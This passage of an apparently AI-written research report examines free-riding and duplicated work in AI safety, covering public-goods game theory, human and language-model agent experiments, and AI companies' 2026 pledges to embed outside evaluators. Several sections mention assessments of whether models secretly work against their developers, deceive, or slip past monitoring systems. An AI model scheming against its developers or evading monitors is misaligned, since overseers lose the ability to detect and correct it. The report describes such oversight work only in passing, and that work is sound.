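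Taking turns can help with this. If the companies switch roles only a limited number of times, one company must test last, and it has no reason to continue past 33%. Sharing the work more evenly still gets the same amount of testing done faster. If the companies keep alternating indefinitely, testing less each turn, no company is last. Each does its part because the others won't take their next turns until its results come in. Keller and colleagues show that this can produce nearly the ideal amount of testing, although more slowly than is ideal.

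The pessimistic result depends on special assumptions. One is that a single success settles the matter, so a company that succeeds has no further use for others' help. In Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), where even a poor option sometimes pays off, one player's testing encourages others to test more. Miaomiao Dong finds that encouragement can also arise when one player has private information, because its continued effort suggests that it is optimistic. Hörner and colleagues' *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) shows that fully efficient testing is possible in a broad class of these games if players can respond to more than their current beliefs about the method. Companies that remember who did the last round of testing may therefore do better than the table suggests.

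### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An organisation can also change another's incentives by committing to pay a share of its costs. In Varian's model, two organisations each make such an offer before deciding how much to contribute. A small offer costs little and can lead the other to do much more work, so each has a reason to make one. In equilibrium, the offers lead to the total contribution that is best for the two together.

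In the example with totals of 15 and 6, the keener organisation would pay about 60% of the cost of each unit and the less keen one about 40%, whichever of them did the work. Both would then want about 23 units. The keener one's earnings would rise from 1,150 to about 1,530. But the less keen one would earn about 1,310, down from the 1,555 it got by free-riding on 15 units, so it would rather not take part. The keener one could compensate it and still gain. Similarly, Faias and colleagues report that small matching grants always benefit everybody if everybody was already contributing, but may not otherwise.

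Such a scheme would be awkward for two AI companies, because each would have to pay part of a competitor's costs and check that the money went to useful safety work rather than work the competitor wanted anyway. A funder that matches evaluators' spending on a shared test faces fewer of these problems.

An assurance contract is a simpler arrangement in which each signatory agrees to contribute only if enough others sign. This condition protects signatories in the same way as the refunds in the previous section. *A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty* (Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta, 2022) cites a result by Admati and Perry that contributing in turn to a threshold good is efficient if contributors get a full refund when the total falls short. Without refunds, it can be inefficient.

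Companies that sign an assurance contract simultaneously are still tempted to free-ride. In the trial that needs three of five companies, a company that expects three others to sign would rather keep its 2. The contract could instead require all five to sign and split the cost of 6 equally. Each company would then get 8.8 by signing and nothing by refusing, so all five should sign. But any one company could then stop the project. If each had a 10% chance of being unable to sign for an unrelated reason, all five would be able to sign only 59% of the time, whereas at least three would be able to 99% of the time.

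Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, apply conditional pledges to a race between two AI developers. A developer that skips precautions moves faster by a factor of $s$, but has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Both developers do better if both are careful, yet each is tempted to skip precautions, when

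$$1 - \frac{1}{s} < p_r < 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, that is a risk between 33% and 78%. Suppose the risk is 50% and the prize is worth 100 per round of a careful race, ignoring the small costs and income along the way. Two careful developers get 50 each, and two careless ones get 37.5 each on average. A careless developer racing a careful one gets 75 on average and leaves the other with almost nothing. A developer that promises unconditionally to be careful therefore gives its rival a reason to be careless.

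A conditional pledge binds only if both developers make it. A developer that refuses will face a careless rival and get 37.5, while one that signs and keeps its word gets 50. Signing and then cheating would still bring 75, so the pledge needs a penalty. In one version, the honest developer can reduce the cheater's speed by 1 by giving up 0.3 of its own, which leaves the cheater behind. Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers that tend to copy successful strategies. Developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheats become the most common in the lower part of the range of risks where the temptation exists. At higher risks, careful developers that don't sign take over. Penalties from an outside institution work about as well as penalties from the other developer.

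Real AI companies would find it hard to meet these conditions. In the model, there are two developers, each can see whether the other has broken its pledge, and there is some way to slow down one that has. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the pledges, but a court would need evidence of what happened inside a company, and a case could easily last longer than the race. They expect similar results with more developers, but if a pledge needs every developer's signature, each additional developer can block it.

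The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. By that measure, skipping precautions is better for the group when the risk of disaster is below 33%, and Han and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers who refuse to sign go unpunished. That may be reasonable if the only harm from a disaster is that the developer loses its prize. If a disaster also harms the public, careful development could be better even when the risk is much lower than 33%, and letting developers opt out would be a weakness of the scheme.

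## What do people and AI agents do in experiments with visible contributions?

When people in laboratory experiments can see each other's contributions, they share the work more evenly than the theory in the previous section predicts. Those who see somebody else contribute little often refuse to make up the shortfall, even when refusing costs them money. Visible contributions help most when nobody wants to pay for a project alone, or when only the first contributor knows whether it is worth doing. AI agents are less predictable. Some give the same amount whatever is at stake, and others keep giving after the group has reached its target.

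The experiments are simple games in which players receive money or tokens and decide how much to keep and how much to put into a shared account that pays everybody. Few of them measured excess contributions, which are the closest thing in these games to duplicated work.

### When contributions add up

The previous section's example, in which the total falls from 15 units to 6 if the keener contributor goes first, comes from an experiment by Gächter and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. The 192 students played in pairs for 15 rounds. A computer paired them at random each round and kept them anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation. Half the students played the game in the example, and the table compares the predictions for that game with what they did.

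| Who went first | Total given (predicted) | Keener player's earnings (predicted) | Less keen player's earnings (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.3 (15) | 1,289 (1,150) | 1,311 (1,555) |
| The less keen | 13.3 (15) | 1,293 (1,150) | 1,269 (1,555) |
| The keener | 10.2 (6) | 1,203 (1,340) | 1,228 (890) |

As predicted, players gave significantly less in total when the keener one went first. The other difference, between 14.3 and 13.3, could easily be due to chance. The drop in total giving was less than half as large as predicted, and going first lowered the keener player's earnings by 86 points instead of raising them by the predicted 190.

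The main reason is that second movers punished free-riders by giving less than the amount that would have earned them the most. When the less keen player went first, the keener one did this in 49% of games. If the less keen player gave nothing, giving 10 tokens instead of 15 lowered the keener player's earnings by about 34 points and the free-rider's by about 191. Most of the punishment followed a first contribution of two tokens or fewer, and punishment became more common as players gained experience.

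Second movers punished in only 9% of games when the keener player went first. Gächter and colleagues think the expectation of punishment was enough to make first movers give more. Second movers also had less to withhold, since their best reply was never more than 6 tokens, and was zero once the first mover had given 6.

The other students played the version in which the players' valuations are so far apart that the order of moves should not affect the total, and Gächter and colleagues detected no effect. The order did affect who contributed. When the player with the higher valuation went first, that player supplied nearly everything, almost exactly as predicted. A second mover can punish a stingy partner by withholding, but can help a generous one only by giving more than is profitable, which the students were much less willing to do. Both kinds of player earned most when they went second,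 so an organisation that expected similar behaviour would have a reason to let others commit first.

Gächter and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), whose players valued the shared account almost equally. The predicted total was only one token different when players moved in turn than when they moved at the same time. First movers tried to exploit their position in the early rounds, but by the end players gave similar amounts whether or not they moved in turn. In a best-shot version, however, players mostly settled on the predicted outcome, in which one of them does all the work. A player in that version couldn't make the outcome fairer and also leave the disadvantaged player better off. People may therefore accept one organisation writing everybody's virology questions more readily than one organisation doing all of a job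 that others could easily share.

Neither experiment tested overprovision. In the first game, even the largest average total was well below the roughly 23 tokens that would have been best for the pair.

### When a project has a minimum cost

Seeing the first contribution is more useful when a project is worthless until contributions reach a minimum. In *Seeds to Succeed*, Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009) tested this with 224 University of Pittsburgh students, who played 14 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Each player could buy up to ten units for a shared account. Every unit paid both players 50 cents, but in some sessions only if the pair bought at least six units, and in others only if they bought at least eight. A player's first three units cost 40 cents each, the next four 70 cents and the last three $1.10, so neither player could profitably reach the minimum alone.

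| Minimum | Projects funded, deciding together | Projects funded, deciding in turn | Effect of taking turns on units given | Effect of taking turns on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | Over 80% | 86% | 0.9 fewer per player | About 25 cents less per round |
| 8 units | 40% | 76% | No significant change | About $1.20 more per round |

A third of contributions were zero when the minimum was eight and players couldn't see each other's contributions. Taking turns almost doubled the number of successful projects without raising average contributions, so players wasted less money on projects that fell short.

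When the project needed at least six units, players gave surprisingly large amounts if they were unsure what their partners would give. About 30% of contributions were large enough to fund the project on their own. Bracha and colleagues suggest that this was insurance, because giving all six units is the best choice for a player who thinks their partner is about as likely to give nothing as to give half. When players took turns, they no longer needed this insurance and gave less. They also earned less, but only because each unit above the minimum still paid each player 50 cents. In a laboratory trial that already has enough volunteers, further recruitment is worth much less, so contributing less could avoid waste. Bracha and colleagues did not test that case or count excess units separately.

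Other experiments have used step-level goods, which are threshold goods that give no return on contributions above the threshold. Bracha and colleagues cite two, by Erev and Rapoport (1990) and Cooper and Stockman (2007), and report that both found more efficient outcomes when players decided in turn.

Taking turns can still fail if the first contributor gives too little. In the six-unit game, the predicted split was one unit from the first player and five from the second. When first players gave one unit, second players let the project fail about 40% of the time. In the eight-unit game, the predicted split was two and six, and projects failed only about 20% of the time when first players gave two. Refusing cost the second player 40 cents in the six-unit game and 70 cents in the eight-unit game, so the difference in failure rates could reflect the money lost as well as the fairness of the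 split. Cooper and Stockman also found that some players gave nothing after an earlier player had free-ridden, even when contributing would have earned them more.

These refusals are a problem for the previous section's solution to the laboratory trial, in which the first two companies decline and the last three pay. If one of those three refused because it thought the arrangement unfair, the trial would not happen. A company that wants others to join a shared trial should probably offer to pay close to an equal share, even if partners who cared only about their own costs and benefits would accept a smaller offer.

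Outside the laboratory, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) sent letters asking for donations towards $3,000 computers for a university. Different letters said that 10%, 33% or 67% of the money was already available. According to Bracha and colleagues, contributions were six times as high at 67% as at 10%. Donors may have given more because little was missing, or because they took a large early gift as a sign that the project was good.

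### When the first contributor knows more

In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) separated the second explanation from the first by using a project with no minimum cost. At Nottingham, 144 students played 18 rounds in changing pairs. Each player could keep 40 pence or make a contribution that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, and only one of the two knew which amount it would be. The payoffs have the same proportions as those in the previous section's example of two companies that suspect a danger.

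In some sessions the uninformed player saw the informed player's choice before deciding, and in others neither saw the other's choice. Out of a possible two contributions per round, pairs made 1.09 when the informed player's choice was visible and 0.71 when it was hidden. The theory predicted a larger difference, 1.37 against 0.32. At the middle value, where contributing is worthwhile only if the other player follows, informed players contributed 75% of the time when their partner could see their choice and 15% when their partner couldn't. They were right to expect followers, since uninformed players contributed 81% of the time after seeing a contribution and only 8% after seeing none.

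In a third set of sessions, players voted on whether to reveal the informed player's choice, and it was revealed only if both agreed. They agreed 81% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements arose because the informed player wanted to keep the choice hidden. Pairs that disagreed then contributed 0.46 times per round, even less than the 0.71 for pairs with no vote. Potters and colleagues conclude that an outsider, such as a fundraiser, would do better to require that the choice be revealed than to leave it to a vote.

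This experiment comes closest to measuring wasted work. When a pair's vote to reveal the informed player's choice failed, uninformed players contributed about a fifth of the time, and a third of those contributions went to a project worth nothing. When the vote passed, uninformed players who saw their informed partner decline to contribute did so themselves only 4% of the time. Similarly, if a well-informed institute publicly declined to test for a supposed danger, others might skip the test too.

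Copying was useful in Potters and colleagues' game because a second contribution was worth as much as the first. If one test is enough, a follower who copies the leader duplicates work. The game can't show whether people would stop copying in that case.

Anwar and Georgalos (2024) tested the model in which players see a few earlier decisions but do not know their own place in the order. They estimated that about a quarter of their subjects behaved as the model predicts. Most of the rest were conditional co-operators, who contributed if they saw others contribute, and few were consistent free-riders. Every contribution in this game adds more to the group than it costs, so subjects could not contribute too much.

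### What carries over to organisations

The results for projects with a minimum cost seem the most likely to apply to AI safety, because knowing how much is missing helps any contributor who cares about the outcome, whether a student or a company. The large effect in List and Lucking-Reiley's fundraising campaign also suggests the result doesn't depend on laboratory conditions.

It is harder to say whether organisations would punish free-riders. The Nottingham students earned about £12 for about an hour, and a student who punished a partner by giving five tokens too few lost at most 34 pence. An AI company that withheld safety work because a rival had done too little could put its own customers at risk. But the students were anonymous and met a new partner every round, so they gained nothing later by punishing. Developers deal with each other for years, so punishing a free-rider might benefit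 the punisher later, and a generous first contributor might get something in return.

Rivalry could matter more than either of these differences. In Potters and colleagues' experiment, no student earned more by leaving a partner worse off, so uninformed players had good reason to trust the informed one. Competing companies have less reason to trust each other.

The games also leave out much of what makes duplication likely. The players knew the rules, each contribution was finished and visible as soon as somebody made it, and there was only one shared account. They never had to choose between twenty possible tests without knowing which ones the others had picked. The experiments can show whether people contribute more or less when they see others' work, but not whether they switch to a different task, which would do more to reduce duplication.

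### AI agents in the volunteer's dilemma

AI companies now delegate some of their research to AI agents, including safety tests such as those run by Anthropic's automated auditor. When several agents share a project, they can leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, as organisations do. Three papers from 2026 test language models in relevant games, but the agents in these games can't talk to each other or divide up tasks.

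In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had language models play seven games, including the volunteer's dilemma, in which one contributor is enough. They used seven families of small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. From each family they took the base model, a version trained on examples of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds.

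When the agents could see the last 40 rounds, the base models volunteered 81% of the time if volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, and 70% if it cost seven-eighths. For the most heavily trained versions, the rates were 46% and 34%. So the agents responded only weakly to cost. In the single-round equilibrium described earlier, a player facing the higher cost would volunteer at most 12.5% of the time, however many others there were.

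These rates don't show how much work the agents duplicated, because Liu and colleagues report how often agents volunteered, not how many did so in the same round. If three agents each volunteer 34% of the time and decide independently, nobody volunteers in 29% of rounds, and two or more do in 27%. If they take turns, they volunteer at nearly the same average rate but duplicate much less work, because almost every round has exactly one volunteer.

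Liu and colleagues also found that behaviour in a single decision was a poor guide to behaviour in a long game. The most heavily trained versions volunteered slightly more often on average than the versions trained only on examples when asked to decide once, but about 7 percentage points less often over 200 rounds. A developer that uses one-off questions to check an agent's willingness to volunteer could easily misjudge what it will do on a long project.

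### AI agents with a shared target

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a threshold game. Six agents start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. After every round, they see what each agent has given. If the total is below the target of 120 units at the end, each agent loses its remaining units with a known probability. The group does best by reaching the target exactly if that probability is above 50%, and by giving nothing if it is lower.

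Waste can be measured directly in this game, because any contribution is useless once the group has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. To count such contributions, Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted partners that always gave the maximum or always gave nothing. The first two columns of figures are for groups made up of copies of one model.

| Model | Units given per agent | Groups reaching the target | Useless units, generous partners | Useless units, partners giving nothing |
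|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 2% | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 100% | 16.2 | 11.1 |

The last two columns count only what an agent gave after the outcome was certain. Six copies of Grok 4.20 gave about 210 units towards a target of 120, so more than 40% of what they gave was excess. Copies of Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so their groups spent about 110 units and still missed the target. Grok's and Gemini's groups always succeeded, but Grok's kept far less of their money, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

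Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero. Human groups in the original version of this game reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%. Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, when contributing could not help anybody. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy paid more, several models answered correctly, but their contributions hardly changed.

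Some models gave less when they were grouped with Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna normally gave about 20 units, but gave only 10.5 when its five partners were copies of Grok. Part of this drop is the crowding out that the theory predicts, since Luna gave less from the start. Claude and Gemini also gave less with Grok, but Qwen did not. Claude and Gemini gave less mainly because the group reached its target sooner and they then stopped contributing.

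Groups that gave exactly enough usually failed when one member was unreliable. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. They usually failed because Qwen gave nothing in the last round. Claude's groups gave about five units more than they needed, which was enough to make up for Qwen's shortfall. This is a reason for evaluators to keep some spare capacity, though far less than Grok's.

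Huynh and colleagues used fast, inexpensive models or versions without extended reasoning, so more capable agents may do better. They also did not show the agents a running total, so an agent had to add up all the past contributions to know whether the target was still out of reach. Some of the useless giving may have come from arithmetic errors.

### Changing what AI agents see

Small changes in the instructions sometimes changed contributions a lot. When Huynh and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, and its groups began to reach the target but contributed far more than necessary. At zero risk, telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered almost eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions but barely affected Grok's.

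Showing agents more past rounds can also make them cooperate less. Liu and colleagues compared agents that saw the last two rounds with agents that saw the last 40. Averaged over six games, including the volunteer's dilemma, the longer history reduced cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the most heavily trained versions, 8 points in the versions trained on examples and 1 point in the base models. In a volunteer's dilemma, less volunteering means fewer duplicated contributions but also more rounds in which nobody acts.

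Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how many other agents each agent could observe. Ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games for 20 rounds, with 12 runs for each setting. All agents received an anonymous summary of the previous round, and some could also see what particular agents had done. More observation tended to help in games where the agents' interests roughly matched the group's, such as searching for a better option when everyone benefits from the discovery. It tended to hurt in games that rewarded free-riding, because the agents copied each other's low contributions.

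In Ilami and Heydari's threshold game, the group's payoff was 23% lower when every agent could see every other than when none could. As agents could observe more of each other, the payoff dropped, recovered almost completely, and then fell to its lowest point at full visibility. They suggest that seeing others' choices both spreads free-riding and helps agents coordinate on reaching the threshold. They measured payoffs rather than excess contributions, and they tested only one model, so it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

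This seems to contradict the experiments with people, in which visible contributions helped most when a project had a minimum cost, but the participants saw different things. Ilami and Heydari's agents saw what others had done in earlier rounds, which shows what kind of partners they are. Bracha and colleagues' second movers saw a contribution to the project they were about to fund, which shows how much is still needed. A useful next experiment would give AI agents a live list of finished and unfinished tasks and count how often two of them still did the same task.

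## How have AI companies responded to one another's public commitments?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, third-party evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Within hours, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The agreements give outsiders much more time inside OpenAI than before, but less access than Altman had promised.

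### The replies to Amodei

Amodei made his promise in an essay that urged AI companies to slow down. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* lists the essay's three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei offered evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).

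*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, links to X posts by five executives. The number X gives each post encodes when it appeared, so the replies can be timed quite precisely. Elon Musk of xAI posted about an hour after Amodei, and Altman two and a half hours after him. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, took nine hours, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft about 30. The letter links to no post from Meta.

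Altman made the clearest commitment, in a post quoted in full in NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). He called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and added "we will do the same", but he did not repeat the word "permanent". Musk wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that AI companies review one another's models. As LBC points out, he did not explicitly commit xAI to Amodei's plan. Hassabis thought "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The open letter treats all five posts as calls for embedded evaluators, which seems to overstate what Musk and Hassabis said.

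### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard, released its letter on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, a non-profit research lab. They asked every leading AI company to embed evaluators and set out five minimum conditions.

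According to the letter, to keep evaluators independent, companies should not own them, do other significant business with them, make payment depend on their findings or retaliate when the findings are unflattering. Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. They should also be free to publish, apart from time-limited redactions that protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property.

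Under the letter's remaining condition, each company would embed several evaluation organisations across a range of risks and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Some of their work would be duplicated, but the duplication would be more useful if readers could see the disagreements.

OpenAI set out its own preferences four days later. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it named four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix what assessors find before they publish. This delay can protect the public from a flaw that attackers could use, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response.

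### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. They are with three evaluators, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, a company that studies the computations inside AI models. The METR agreement centres on a reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

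| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, saved copies from training, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
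| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring systems | Saved copies of the model, recorded attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

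Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although two months earlier its chief executive had signed the letter asking for employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

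Apollo also works under restrictions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,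 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

According to the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". That could cover nearly everything Transluce learns inside the company, whereas the open letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. It could report a serious problem in that model to the Safety and Security Committee of the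 OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not to the public.

Apollo will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work. It may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts OpenAI's account of them.

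In October, before the agreements were signed, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, but the dismissals may still make other employees more cautious about what they tell assessors.

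The agreements are a large improvement on what OpenAI allowed before, though critics are right that they fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and now has four months. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system during a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That was about six researcher-weeks, while Apollo's six people would put in roughly 100 if they all worked full time. METR and Redwood also had to let OpenAI redact their public summary and could not disclose the redactions, whereas Apollo and Transluce can at least say when restrictions affected their conclusions.

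The four assignments overlap somewhat. Apollo will look for subversion in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, and Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own tests would catch deception. The overlap could provide useful replication if the assessors examine some of the same models and compare results. If their reports cover different models, readers will have trouble telling whether a disagreement comes from the models or the methods. All four assessors work on alignment and safeguards, so this first phase does little to fill the gaps described earlier in testing for chemical weapons or AI self-improvement. OpenAI has met the letter's request for several evaluators more fully than its request for a range of risks.

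By early December OpenAI had made agreements and given some access, but there were few results. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January at the earliest, and Apollo's four months in mid-March, even if its team started on the day of the announcement. The findings METR and Redwood published in October came from work they had finished a month before Altman made his promise. The agreements show only what OpenAI did, not how far Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have gone.

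### Will companies have to wait for the same evaluators?

If several companies keep their promises at once, they will need many of the same evaluators. The CNBC report describes these evaluators as a few small groups, mostly non-profits, and says it isn't settled how they should be funded. METR, Apollo and Transluce already have work at OpenAI.

Suppose six companies each want an assessment like Apollo's, and Apollo can field two teams of six people. It could then serve two companies every four months. The last two would wait eight months to start and a year for results. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and released Astra in September, so the last companies in line might have replaced their models before anybody assessed them.

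Permanent access would make the shortage worse, because a team that stays at one company can't evaluate another. In this example, two companies would have permanent evaluators and the other four would have none. Short assessments cover more companies but reveal less about each one, and a developer may change its practices after the evaluators leave.

Companies also worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to their rivals, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". If assessors have to wait between working inside one developer and entering another, fewer are available at any time. With a four-month break between assessments, the last two companies in the example would wait 16 months to start instead of eight.

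The need for independence complicates paying for more evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. This removes one reason to be lenient with OpenAI, but somebody else must pay the staff. If the developers all assume that donors will do so, they could free-ride on those donors even while keeping their promises to give evaluators access.

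In a queue, one company makes it harder for another to keep its promise by hiring or occupying the evaluators that both need. This differs from crowding out, in which a company chooses to do less. Having companies review one another's models, as Musk suggested, would ease the shortage, but the reviewers would be competitors. Later assessments may also take less work, because evaluators can reuse tools and methods at a second company. A queue seems likely if most of the companies keep their promises; otherwise, there may be plenty of evaluators.

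### Promises made together

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies jointly agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

The leading companies had begun copying one another before they signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic released the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The joint promise therefore probably changed less at these three companies than at others that had published nothing. It also set a deadline, which made it easy to see who had missed it. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025, so most but apparently not all of the signatories had produced one. Companies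 promised little outside replication in those frameworks, so the Seoul commitments did more to get them to publish documents than to accept checks on their work.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came 17 days after Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware reported it under the headline *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Of these signatories, Meta and Nvidia do not appear among the September posts cited in the evaluators' letter. Microsoft does, but it did not sign the accord.

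A joint promise can attract more companies by requiring less of each. The accord encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which is much less demanding than permanent, employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its four agreements to the accord when it announced them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September and thinks it may be retreating to the weaker commitment. If the accord becomes the accepted standard, OpenAI could meet it without ever doing what Altman said it would, though OpenAI might reply that a pilot is a sensible way to start.

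### Promises that depend on a competitor

Two well-known promises by AI companies depend on what competitors do. Unlike the conditional pledges described earlier, neither gives rivals a reason to make the same promise.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the promise so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change responds to a real problem, because if Anthropic paused alone, a less careful rival could take the lead and the world might be no safer. But the new condition means a rival can release Anthropic from its promise by catching up. A pledge to pause if named rivals also paused would have let those rivals slow Anthropic down by pausing themselves.

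The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed along with 15 other companies. They rule out developing a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic still weakened its own version of this promise less than two years later.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

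If OpenAI kept this promise, the two companies' safety researchers could share methods and stop repeating each other's failed experiments. But it is uncertain whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. The clause doesn't name a rival or require a promise in return, and it lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to success.

These two promises would have the most effect when one company is far ahead. Anthropic would have to pause if it were the clear leader and lacked adequate safeguards, and OpenAI would have to help a clear leader that it trusted. In a close race, when both companies are most tempted to cut corners, Anthropic's promise lapses and OpenAI can reasonably say that no other project is about to build AGI first.

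### Matching, crowding out or neither?

In September, AI companies seem to have matched one another's promises. Altman replied the same day, referring to Amodei's proposal and adopting its language. Nobody suggested that Anthropic's evaluators made other companies' evaluators unnecessary.

The lack of crowding out is not surprising, because an evaluator inside Anthropic learns little about OpenAI's models. Embedded evaluations are therefore closer to the weakest-link case than to one in which efforts add up. Crowding out would be more likely in work that companies can share, such as developing methods for monitoring AI agents. Neither the September promises nor the November agreements show whether it happened there.

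OpenAI's response looks more like partial matching. It may have done only what it already wanted to do, like the less keen organisation in the earlier weakest-link example. Altman may instead have promised too much on the day, with the company's lawyers and security staff later cutting it back, or OpenAI may really be starting small. Transluce says that it and OpenAI plan a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

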